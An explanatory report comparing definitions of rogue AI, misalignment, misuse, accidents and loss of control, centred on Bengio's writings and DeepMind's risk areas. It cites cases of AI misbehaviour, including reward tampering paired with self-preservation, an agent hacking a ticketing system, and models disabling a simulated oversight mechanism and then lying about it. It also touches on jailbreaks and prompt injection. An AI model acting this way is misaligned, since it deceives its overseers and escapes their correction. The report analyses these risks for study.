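# Rogue AI: what the term means and how it relates to misuse, misalignment and accidents

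## What do misuse, misalignment, accident and structural risk mean?

In 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined a rogue AI as an AI system that acts on its own in ways catastrophically harmful to people, whatever the cause. Most researchers who write about the dangers of AI instead group them by cause. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm with an AI system. In misalignment, the system works against what people wanted from it. In an accident, nobody wanted the harm. Structural risks arise when competition and incentives produce harm that no single party could have prevented.

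These two ways of talking conflict even in quite simple cases. Suppose a person orders an AI agent to kill as many people as it can, and the agent obeys. A human wanted the deaths, so this looks like misuse. But the human may have typed one sentence and done nothing more. The agent chose the targets, the weapons and the timing, and perhaps nobody could have stopped it once it began, which is roughly what people picture when they hear that an AI has gone rogue. Classifying the case depends on how the terms are defined, and their definitions are less settled than they look.

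### Agents, principals and "aligned with whom?"

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents interact with one another, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome, and repeats. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot would only draft, then read the reply and decide what to do next.

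Beyond that, definitions vary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would probably include a thermostat. Their own definition is stricter and requires "increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across multiple domains, with limited external control". Limited external control describes autonomy, which they find in some form in all seven definitions. An autonomous system works out a sequence of actions and carries it out without step-by-step guidance.

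An agent's autonomy can range from pausing often for human approval to deciding and acting alone. From here on, "autonomous" describes a system that acts in the world without a human approving each action and that sets its own subgoals to reach a goal.

The term "principal" comes from law and economics. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use it for the party that delegates a task and "agent" for the party that takes it on. "Agent" can therefore mean something that pursues goals or something that acts for somebody else, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, warns that computer scientists use the word differently from lawyers and economists. An AI system can have several principals at once, such as the company that developed it, the business that operates a product built on it, and the user who gives it instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow that another AI system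 may sometimes be a principal.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "autonomous" more strictly. An agent is autonomous only if it has no principal, meaning someone who retains the authority to revoke or override its goals. The killing agent is therefore not autonomous while its owner can still call it off, however freely it operates. An agent that another agent built and then let go of would be autonomous from its first step. This definition concerns who holds authority over the system, while the ordinary sense concerns how the system behaves, and the two are easy to confuse.

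Korinek and Balwit argue that a principal who wants to benefit from an agent's greater skill or knowledge has to give it some freedom to use them, and that this freedom causes problems when the agent's goals differ from hers. They identify three steps that can go wrong. The principal has to work out what she wants, she has to convey it to the system, and the system has to turn it into the right actions. Alignment, in its simplest sense, means that all three steps succeed.

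Whether a system counts as aligned depends on whose goals it is measured against. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where the system's goals fit those of its operator, from social alignment, where they fit the goals of society, taking into account everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out data on race because he wants to avoid racial bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools and makes biased decisions anyway, which is a failure of direct alignment. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network. It does so but also increases political polarisation, and Mark leaves it running. The system is directly aligned but not socially aligned. If Mark had minded the polarisation, the same behaviour would also have been a failure of direct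 alignment.

The killing agent is an extreme version of Mark's case. It does exactly what its user asks, but for everyone else it is about as misaligned as a system can be. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists such conflicts, including those where the agent is favoured over the user, the developer over the user, or the developer over society. The killing agent belongs in the category where the user is favoured at the expense of society. A claim that a system is aligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies with whom.

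In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks), would be dangerous whether or not it was aligned, because an aligned system would also obey people with bad intentions. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that in principle there could be alignment methods that don't raise this risk.

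### Where the split comes from

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the prevailing approach as dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risks involve people using AI "in an unethical manner". The clearest cases are malicious uses, such as deepfakes or drones that carry explosives. Accident risks involve harm from "AI systems behaving in unintended ways", such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes.

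They objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system malfunctions, though the chain of causes is often much longer. They gave the example of Europe's railways, which on one reading (disputed, as they acknowledge) helped cause the First World War. On that reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended.

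So they proposed a third, structural perspective, which differs from the other two in what would have had to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and for an accident, it is how careful or competent an engineer was. The structural perspective is for situations where changing any one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask what made the slope so steep than to ask who set it off.

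AI can change the structure around it. For instance, better data processing could let one state track another's nuclear submarines, so that both felt pressure to strike early in a crisis. The structure can also affect how AI is built and used, as it did before an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

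Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have objected to asking whether the Uber crash was an accident or a structural risk, since they offered structure as a way of looking at any risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, makes the same point. If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is "structural", because all of it can be looked at that way. Many later writers have still treated structural risk as a separate category.

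### Google DeepMind's four areas

The most careful version of these categories comes from Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, names four "risk areas".

| Area | Definition | Example | Key driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user "intentionally instructs" the system to do harm that the developer did not want | An AI system helps a hacker to attack critical infrastructure | The user is an adversary |
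| Misalignment | The system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | An AI system gives confident answers that survive human checking and that it knows to be wrong | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" without knowing that they would | An agent running a power grid burns out a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance | The real world is complex |
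| Structural risks | Harm from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, which no change to one person or one system would have prevented | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities | Incentives and culture |

A harm is misuse if the user asked for it or intended it. If the user did neither, it is misalignment when the system "knew" it was causing harm the developer did not want, and a mistake when the system did not know. A harm is structural if no human or AI intended it and its cause stretched over enough time that people could in principle have stepped in.

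Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether the system "knows" the reason for its behaviour, and they define "know" broadly. A system knows a reason if the reason lies in the system or in its training, even if the system cannot put it into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason. A lending program that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, so the category covers much more than the scheming machines of fiction. A joke about death told to someone who happens to be at a funeral is a mistake, because the system had no way to learn about the funeral. The definition also means, as they point out, that one can look for misalignment by examining the model alone, whereas the other three areas require examining the circumstances in which people use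 it.

The scheme defines both misuse and misalignment as departures from what the developer intended, so it leaves out harm that the developer intends. If the person who orders the killing is a customer of an AI company, the case is plainly misuse. But if that person built the system for that purpose, neither definition fits as written. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's looser wording, people using AI unethically, covers both cases.

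Shah and colleagues state that their four areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and leave things out. Their example of overlap is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which involves both misuse and misalignment. They grouped dangers that call for similar defences. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. To deal with misalignment, it tries to train the system better, and also monitors it and limits its access, as it would with an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, and structural risks to new norms and institutions.

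### Two senses of "accident"

DeepMind's blog post announcing the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), by Dragan, Shah and colleagues, calls the third area "accidents" instead of "mistakes". This puts the post at odds with the 2019 essay. In one of the post's examples, an AI system asked to book cinema tickets hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. Dragan and colleagues classify this as misalignment, and so not as an accident, but under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition it is an accident because the system behaves in an unintended way.

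"Accident" can mean any harm that no human intended, including harm from misalignment, or only harm caused by errors. From here on, this report uses "accident" in the wider sense and DeepMind's other word, "mistake", for the narrower one.

Some people would rather drop the word "accident". Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that it excuses developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the harm, when in his view the most likely catastrophe comes from companies that take an obvious risk for private gain. He also objected to "misuse", because it suggests a villain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" didn't excuse developers to him, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him,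 "structural" was the word that sounded as though no one did wrong.

The disagreement was only partly about connotations. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Krueger what he would call the difference between an AGI that kills everyone when the people who turned it on did not want that, and one that does so when they did. He said newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI killing everyone is about the deliberate kind. That is a good reason to keep some such distinction, and the wide sense of "accident" provides one. It does not excuse anyone, since an accident in this sense can involve gross negligence or even begin with bad intentions. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, counted the case of a would-be dictator who fails to align his AI as an accident, because what he wanted from it makes no difference if he can't get it.

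All of these schemes sort harm by its cause. The *Clarifications* post later reduced the causes to malintent, incompetence and incentives, usually in some mixture. Shah and colleagues explicitly group risks by features such as which actor has bad intent, not by domains such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. An AI agent could therefore break into a hospital's computers with exactly the same commands in several cases that are classed differently. The break-in is misuse if a criminal told the agent to do it, misalignment if the agent did it knowingly to finish some harmless task faster, and a mistake if the agent had wrong information about whose computers they were. If every firm in the market had dropped human approval to keep up with its rivals, the case also has a structural side.

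In DeepMind's scheme, a biased loan decision and a system that deliberately disempowers humanity are both misalignment, because the categories don't depend on the size of the harm.

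## How does Yoshua Bengio define a rogue AI?

Bengio's definition, by contrast, depends on the size of the harm. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, set it out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post of 22 May 2023. The post contains two hypotheses, two definitions and three claims, with a counter-argument and a rebuttal under two of the claims.

Under Bengio's Definition 1, an AI system is *potentially* rogue if it is autonomous and "could behave" so as to cause a catastrophe for "a large fraction of humans". He adds that this might endanger whole societies, the human species or the biosphere.

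### The definition word by word

Bengio's post defines only a "potentially rogue AI", a system that could behave in this way, whether or not it ever does. An agent that could design and release a pandemic virus, with nothing to rule that out, would be potentially rogue even if it only ever sorted invoices. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which summarised the post, used the same sentence to define "rogue AI". Bengio also drops "potentially" at one point, when he imagines a murderous person who already has access to "a rogue AI" before asking it to destroy humanity.

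Four months later, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) defined the shorter term, "rogue AI", as a powerful and dangerous system that "attempts to execute harmful goals, irrespective of whether the outcomes are intended by humans". Under this definition, a system that tries to execute a harmful goal and fails is still rogue. From here on, this report uses "potentially rogue AI" for a system that could behave catastrophically and "rogue AI" for one that does.

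The word "autonomous" excludes a chatbot that explains to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen, even if millions die, because a human carries out the attack. But a fairly simple program can turn a chatbot into an autonomous agent by carrying out its suggestions, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT in 2023. Bengio's preferred design, an AI that only learns to understand the world and answers questions, would stay outside the definition until someone wrote such a program around it.

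Definition 1 doesn't specify whether approval obtained by manipulation counts as a human check. A person could approve every action a system takes while the system chooses what to tell that person. Bengio argues in his next blog post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that an AI without internet access can still influence the people who talk to it.

Whether an AI "could behave" as Definition 1 describes depends on both its abilities and its goals. A chess program plays better than any human and pursues a goal, but it can only make chess moves, so it is not potentially rogue. The definition sets no minimum level of intelligence. Bengio's claims concern superintelligence (AI smarter than humans across the board), but in the FAQ he says that a virus, which is hardly intelligent, could destroy humanity. An agent that was good at designing pathogens and mediocre at everything else could therefore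 count.

The harm has to be catastrophic, which rules out the fatal Uber crash, the biased lending program and the agent that breaks into one hospital's computers. In the FAQ, Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy among the catastrophes that concern him, so an AI that put everyone under a permanent tyranny without killing anyone would qualify.

Bengio gives no number for "a large fraction of humans". He contrasts rogue AI with a nuclear bomb, which would "only" destroy a city or a region, so an autonomous weapon that flattened one city would probably not meet his definition. Yet the first malicious person his post describes wants to destroy humanity "or a part of it". The definition's wording could exclude an AI that wiped out a people of ten million, roughly one human in eight hundred, though it would be strange to say that such an AI had not gone rogue.

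The definition also applies to one system at a time. If thousands of modest AI systems together pushed people out of every important decision, the harm could be enormous even though no single system could cause it. None of those systems would be potentially rogue under Definition 1 as written.

### What a rogue AI doesn't need

Bengio's definition leaves out malice and several other things that people associate with rogue machines. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say the disasters they have in mind would result from AIs trying to achieve their goals, not from ill will like that of a fictional villain.

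The system also does not have to be conscious. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written about a year after the FAQ, Bengio calls consciousness poorly understood and doubts that it matters to the danger. The ability to kill people and the goal of doing so are enough to make a system very dangerous unless people find a way to prevent or counter it.

An AI also doesn't have to disobey anyone to count as rogue under Bengio's definition, since one that follows a murderous order to the letter behaves catastrophically. Nor does it have to escape from the computers it runs on. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio describes an AI that copies itself from computer to computer and resists being shut down, but only as something a self-preserving AI might do. A system could also cause a catastrophe while running on servers its owner pays for, with the owner's full permission.

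Bengio's Definition 1 mentions only behaviour, so the harm can have any origin. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) instead defines rogue AIs as systems that "pursue goals against our interests", which makes a conflict of goals part of the term. Bengio predicts that the most likely rogue AIs are goal-driven, but he doesn't include this in his definition.

### Goals of its own, measured against humanity

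Under Definition 2, an autonomous, goal-directed entity sets and tries to achieve its own goals, "possibly as subgoals of human-provided goals", and can act on them. If a manager tells an AI agent to raise a factory's output, and the agent decides that it first needs a cheaper supplier, the agent has set its own subgoal, which is enough for autonomy in Bengio's sense. An agent can therefore be autonomous while following orders, including an order to kill. Bengio reserves "fully autonomous" for an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, which he considers the most dangerous case.

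His argument then goes as follows:

- He assumes that machines can reach human-level intelligence, and that a machine which learned as well as a human would overtake us because computers can copy themselves, share what they learn and read far more.
- Claim 1 follows from those hypotheses. People could build a superintelligent agent that pursues goals, since they already know how to train goal-directed systems at some level of performance.
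- Claim 2 is about which of these agents are dangerous. A superintelligent agent is potentially rogue if its goals "do not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere".
- Claim 3 combines the two. People could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know how to build superintelligence, because nothing ensures that the agent they build will have the right goals.

Bengio says Claim 2 basically follows from his definitions. An agent smarter than every human, with goals that don't guarantee respect for human needs, could behave catastrophically, and that possibility is all Definition 1 requires. He says the agent must be aligned with human rights and values closely enough to *guarantee* that it avoids harming humanity.

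Bengio defines a rogue AI by the harm it could do to humanity, whether or not it follows the wishes of its user or developer. A superintelligent agent that carried out its owner's every wish would fail the test in Claim 2, because the owner might one day wish for something terrible, while an agent that refused such an order could pass. This standard is close to what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment.

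Bengio does not always use this measure. In the same post's summary, he describes the alignment problem as a mismatch between what humans truly intend and what the AI understands and does. According to a World Economic Forum profile (2026), he describes misalignment as the problem of making AIs "behave according to our instructions". The agent that obeys an order to kill would be aligned by that standard but not by the one in Claim 2.

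Humanity is also a difficult standard to measure anything against. In the FAQ, Bengio concedes that people don't agree on what they want from an AI or how to express it formally. This hardly matters for mass killing, which almost any version of human values forbids. It matters more for an AI that reorganises an economy or a government, which some people might welcome and others might call a catastrophe.

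Claim 2 is narrower than Definition 1 in that it concerns an agent's goals, while the definition concerns what the agent could do. An agent with good goals could still cause a disaster if it badly misunderstood the world, and Definition 1 would cover that agent.

### Where a rogue AI could come from

Bengio thinks the fastest way a rogue AI could arise is for somebody to build one on purpose. He suggests hatred, anger at injustice, religious cults, sociopathy and psychosis as possible motives. People with such motives are rare and usually lack the means to kill on a global scale, but a public recipe for a powerful agent would give them the means, especially if hardware kept getting cheaper. They might not need to program, since they could state the goal in plain language. ChatGPT's developers had trained it to avoid bad behaviour, but within months users had found prompts that got round the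 restrictions. In the FAQ, Bengio mentions Chaos-GPT, a joke version of Auto-GPT that somebody had instructed to destroy humanity, though it was far too weak to do any damage.

Harmful subgoals are a broader route, which Bengio considers less well understood. People give an agent an order that isn't meant to cause a catastrophe, and the agent works out a catastrophic way to fulfil it. In his main example, people ask an AI to fix climate change. The AI finds that humans are the main obstacle and designs a virus that kills a large part of the population. The people may even have told the AI to do no harm, but their instructions were "not clear enough on what harm meant". In other examples, an AI turns most of the planet into a giant computer to get more processing power, and a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles.

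In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio explains why an AI clever enough to design such a virus might still act on a mistaken reading of "harm". The AI has a main goal, G, and safety instructions, S. Nobody can write a complete list of what is unacceptable, so S is only an approximation in ordinary language. If there is an easy way to reach G that respects S on every reading, there is no problem. Otherwise, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to settle on a reading of S that fits the wording but not the intent. For example, if S forbids the AI to injure anyone, a virus that makes people infertile might be allowed on a narrow reading. A more intelligent AI can find more such readings, which can make the problem worse. In the FAQ, Bengio says that an AI can understand what we want and still not do it.

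Wireheading gets its name from an experiment in which an animal can press a lever to get pleasure through a wire in its brain. The animal soon presses the lever all the time and eventually dies because it stops eating and drinking. Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well. If a system finds a way to raise the number without doing the task, keeping the reward coming may become its dominant goal and outweigh any rules people gave it.

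Unlike the animal, which destroys only itself, an AI would have a reason to stop anyone who might cut off its reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain this in their 2025 paper, which calls an AI's interference with its own reward "reward tampering". They report that one leading AI developer had already seen a model try this and fail. They also cite a theoretical result that, where tampering is feasible, combining it with self-preservation is the optimal strategy for maximising reward.

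Bengio argues that a potentially rogue AI could emerge through selection among competing AIs, even if no one builds it to kill or gives it a badly worded order. Thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers make small changes to AI systems. Companies and armies keep the versions that perform best, and people copy them. He argues that more autonomous systems tend to do better because they can go out and get the information they need, so repeated rounds of selection favour autonomy. If survival becomes the dominant goal of one of these systems, it is potentially rogue. The argument depends on competition rewarding power more than good behaviour. Customers also drop products that harm them, and Bengio doesn't say in the post how strong that pressure might be.

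Bengio also discusses the possibility that people make AI systems in their own image. Someone who wants a companion, or who is fascinated by the idea of creating a human-like being, might give an AI a survival instinct without wishing to hurt anybody. Evolution gave animals this instinct when no single animal had massive destructive powers, and Bengio thinks we should never build it into a superintelligence.

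### Why a small mismatch can matter

Bengio uses an analogy to corporations to answer the objection to Claim 2 that alignment might not have to be perfect, since an AI with nearly right goals may produce nearly right results. He treats corporations as a special kind of artificial intelligence made of people.

Society wants corporations to supply useful goods and services without doing harm. It can't just order them to do that, so it gives them a measurable goal, roughly to maximise profit while obeying the law. This works reasonably well, but the goal differs slightly from what society wanted. Small firms can't exploit the difference much, but more powerful firms find more loopholes. They become monopolies until antitrust laws stop them, or they pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than cleaning up. They also lobby to change the law, which Bengio compares to wireheading because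 the corporation is influencing the objective that others set for it. At the extreme, he says, this produces criminal organisations.

In this analogy, the same instruction does more harm when whoever follows it is more powerful. In the FAQ, Bengio adds that we rarely notice this effect between individuals because most people have comparable intelligence, and many weaker people can combine against a stronger one, as they do in a democracy. A superintelligent AI might not be constrained in this way.

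The analogy with corporations supports the mechanism better than the scale of the disaster. Corporations have caused great harm without destroying humanity, partly because governments could change the rules after each abuse, and partly because corporations need employees, who can refuse to take part or report what they see. Bengio asks us to imagine something smarter than the largest corporation that could act without humans, and he doubts that we would get many chances to patch the rules for a superintelligence. These are reasons to expect AI to be worse than corporations, but the history of corporations can't show how much worse. He admits in the post that the severity of the harm from a given misalignment is unknown.

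### Does "could" cover too many systems?

Nobody currently knows how to guarantee that a superintelligent agent would behave well. If that is right, every superintelligent agent that people might build with today's methods is potentially rogue, whether it comes from the most careful company or a reckless one.

Whether an agent could behave catastrophically also depends on the circumstances considered. Suppose an agent refuses all murderous orders, but a skilled user can remove its restrictions. Bengio's use of the ChatGPT jailbreaks suggests that this agent would count as potentially rogue, in which case so would almost any sufficiently capable agent that outsiders can tamper with. The rest of the world matters too. An agent that could otherwise kill a billion people with a new virus might be unable to do so if the world could make and distribute a vaccine within days.

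This breadth is mostly deliberate. Bengio notes that Claim 2 leaves open whether the AI *will* harm humanity, and asks whether we should take the chance. He wants to identify what people should avoid building before anyone can calculate the odds, so it makes sense to include every powerful agent that is not guaranteed to be safe. Laws on explosives similarly apply to dynamite that never goes off. The policy he proposed in the post was wider still. He suggested that a good start would be to ban powerful systems, "say beyond the abilities of GPT-4", that have autonomy and agency. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, and Bengio did not think any existing system was dangerous enough for people to lose control of it. The ban would have left a margin of safety by covering many agents that weren't potentially rogue.

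A drawback of the label "potentially rogue" is that it doesn't show how likely a disaster is, and applying it to an agent doesn't accuse the agent or its makers of anything. In the FAQ, Bengio introduced a more precise word for ability alone. A *superdangerous* AI outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks and would pose a significant threat to humanity if it had goals that could lead to catastrophe. A superdangerous AI that was somehow guaranteed to behave well would not be potentially rogue. The new word separates what a system can do from what it will try to do, which "could" combines in the definition of "potentially rogue".

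### Intended and unintended catastrophe

The FAQ also contains Bengio's clearest attempt to put the origins into numbers. He asks readers to estimate the probability of four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its regulations:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to achieve something with catastrophic consequences.
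- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: even if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

B is meant for the genocidal user and C for the careless one, though the wording of B would also fit a person who wants the goal and hasn't thought about the consequences. The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

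P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. With invented figures of 50% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 50% for D, the bracket comes to 44% and the total risk is 11%. If no one had murderous intentions, B would fall to zero, but the risk would still be 7.5%. If researchers solved accidental misalignment but murderous intentions remained, the risk would be 5%. With these numbers, neither change comes close to removing the danger by itself, which is the practical reason for including both kinds of origin in one definition.

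Some defences work against both. Bengio says that restricting access to such AI by a factor of a thousand would cut the overall risk by almost the same factor. D covers defences that don't depend on the cause. It also accounts for the possibility that someone stops the AI in time, which Definition 1 does not.

The formula treats B and C as independent, which is probably wrong. A world careless enough to allow one would be more likely to allow the other, so the chance of at least one happening would be lower than the formula gives. Bengio presents the formula only as an approximation and recommends averaging its result over a range of expert estimates.

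### The 2025 version

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues emphasize irreversible loss of human control over AI agents. They say this could happen through "technical failures, corner cutting, or intentional malicious use", and that any of these could lead to one or more rogue AIs. The paper keeps most of the origins of rogue AI that Bengio described in 2023. Malicious use covers builders who want to kill people, and corner cutting covers developers who skimp on safety because of competition. The paper also discusses people who would deploy a self-preserving AI because they want more intelligent machines to replace humanity.

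The paper describes technical failure more precisely than the post does. Goal misspecification happens when people state a goal that can be interpreted in several ways, as in the climate example. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when they state the goal perfectly. The AI learns a goal other than the one its developers intended, but it behaves well throughout training and testing, so the difference only shows up once people are using the system. Bengio did not list goal misgeneralisation separately in 2023. It is troubling because a developer could give perfect instructions, see good test results and still release a potentially rogue AI.

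The paper also treats agency as a matter of degree. It depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and what actions are open to it (its *affordances*). A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but has no affordances, since they cannot act on the world. The autonomy in Definition 1 therefore also comes in degrees, and developers can reduce the danger by limiting any of the three.

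Bengio has not always used "loss of control" in the same sense. In comments to a US government advisory committee, he used it for the unintentional creation of rogue AIs, as distinct from people intentionally creating them as harmful tools. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* says that loss of control can itself be intentional or unintentional, and by 2025 he counted malicious use among its causes. This broader sense is awkward to apply if a murderer's AI obeys him until the end, because the rest of humanity has lost control of it but he hasn't.

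Bengio's more recent paper, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), divides the catastrophic risks of transformative AI into three kinds: weak actors using it to cause chaos, strong actors using it to gather power, and people losing control to rogue AIs. This division may avoid the problem, because the lone murderer with an obedient AI, the first case in the 2023 post, seems to fit best under the first kind.

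## How do other definitions of rogue AI and loss of control differ?

Writers on AI safety use "rogue AI" in more than one sense, and many avoid it and write about "loss of control" instead. The two terms overlap so much that it is easy to take one for the other, but an AI can fit either without fitting the other. The definitions differ mainly in how they answer five questions:

- Must the system be autonomous?
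- Must it act against its principals, the people it is supposed to act for?
- How large must the harm be?
- Must control be hard to regain?
- Does a mere possibility count?

Bengio calls an AI rogue only if it is autonomous and causes catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. An AI that obeys its principals perfectly can still be rogue, and his definition doesn't mention whether anybody could regain control of it. An autonomous AI that could cause such harm but hasn't is only potentially rogue.

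### Goals against "our" interests

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside define rogue AIs as systems that "pursue goals against our interests", which is hard to apply mainly because "our" is ambiguous. If it means humanity, the agent that obeys an order to kill is rogue, as it is for Bengio. If it means the people who built or run the system, that agent is not rogue, but an AI that reported its own developer to the police for fraud would be, since it would be working against the developer's interests.

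The definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors has no minimum for harm. A customer-service agent that has learned to keep its calls short by hanging up on people pursues a goal against its customers' interests without endangering anyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors were writing about catastrophes and probably didn't have such an agent in mind, but their definition covers it, while Bengio's does not.

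In another respect their definition is narrower than Bengio's, because it requires the system to have a harmful goal. An agent with good goals that causes a catastrophe because it has the wrong data is rogue under his definition but not under theirs.

An AI that might one day adopt a harmful goal doesn't meet this definition either, because it is not yet pursuing one. The definition also doesn't address whether people could stop the system, which is the main condition in most definitions of loss of control.

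### Out of "anyone's" control

The most widely negotiated definition of loss of control comes from a series of reports that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which Bengio chaired and 96 experts wrote, describes scenarios where general-purpose AI, whether a single system or several, ends up "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path to regaining control". General-purpose systems are those that can do a wide variety of tasks.

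Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) changed the last condition in the second edition, published in February. Regaining control now has to be "either extremely costly or impossible", although their executive summary keeps the older wording. Suppose an AI has spread through the computers of a country's banks and hospitals, and the government could remove it by replacing every machine over five years. This case may not meet the 2025 definition, because there is a clear path to regaining control, but it does meet the 2026 definition, because that path is extremely costly.

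The word "anyone's" separates these definitions from Bengio's definition of a rogue AI. If one person can still direct the system or switch it off, it is not outside anyone's control, whatever that person does with it. The case of the murderer and his obedient AI, which fitted badly with Bengio's broader uses of "loss of control", is therefore not loss of control under these definitions.

Neither edition sets a minimum for harm. Bengio and colleagues write that the scenarios vary in severity and that experts disagree about the worst of them. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2026 edition concentrates on "particularly severe scenarios", but severity there refers to the difficulty of regaining control, and a system could be very hard to bring back under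 control and still do little damage.

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish active from passive loss of control, a distinction taken from the 2025 edition. Loss of control is active when AI systems undermine human control. It is passive when people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that its widespread use undermines their control. The passive kind doesn't require autonomy as this report uses the word. For example, a ministry could have an official sign every recommendation an AI system makes, and after some years the officials might sign them all without reading them, even though a human would still have approved each action.

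The 2026 edition covers active loss of control in detail and names three factors that would allow it:

- **Capability.** The systems have abilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving people, evading monitoring, carrying out long plans, and making copies of themselves.
- **Propensity.** They tend to use those abilities in ways that lead to a loss of control.
- **Opportunity.** People deploy them where they have, or can gain, the access they need to cause harm.

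Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. An agent that can rent cloud computers has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

An agent that is potentially rogue in Bengio's sense might meet only the capability condition. Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that AI systems did not yet have this capability, although researchers had seen rudimentary forms of it in laboratories. For example, when experimenters told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This is also some evidence of propensity, but the instruction encouraged the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often models would do such things without such an instruction.

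The definition covers actual events. If the three factors are present but the system hasn't yet escaped, loss of control is a risk but hasn't occurred.

### A deliberate "malfunction"

Both editions divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and both put loss of control under malfunctions. In 2025, Bengio introduced malfunctions as a source of harm that can arise even when users don't mean to hurt anyone. An AI whose goals went wrong during training fits naturally in this category.

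But in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also write that somebody could build an AI system to undermine human control, or order one to. That person might act out of malice, because they believe people ought to have less control over AI, or because they have become attached to an AI system and want to free it from its restrictions for ethical reasons. An AI that escapes because its maker built it to escape is working as intended, so it seems odd to call this a malfunction.

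The most likely explanation is that the classification follows the typical case. Bengio and colleagues call misalignment "a more common concern" than deliberate direction, and say it is very uncertain how many people have such motives or could act on them. The shared classification also makes sense for many of the defences they discuss. Monitoring a model's reasoning, examining its internal workings and making safeguards harder to undermine could all help against an AI that is trying to escape, whether or not a person directed it to. Alignment methods are an exception, since a person who wanted an AI to escape could use them to make it pursue that goal more reliably.

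The chapter on malfunctions includes another deliberate harm besides loss of control. A box in the part on reliability describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a website or in a database, and an agent that reads them starts to act against its user. Calling this a malfunction makes sense if the measure is what the user wanted, since the attacker intended it. Similarly, an AI that escapes on its maker's orders could be said to have malfunctioned from the point of view of everyone else.

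That reading makes the label fit, but it conflicts with the description of malfunctions as unintended harm. It also makes the deliberate cases harder to find. The chapter on malicious use has headings for criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none for people who set an AI loose on purpose. Someone reading only the headings could conclude that loss of control is always an accident.

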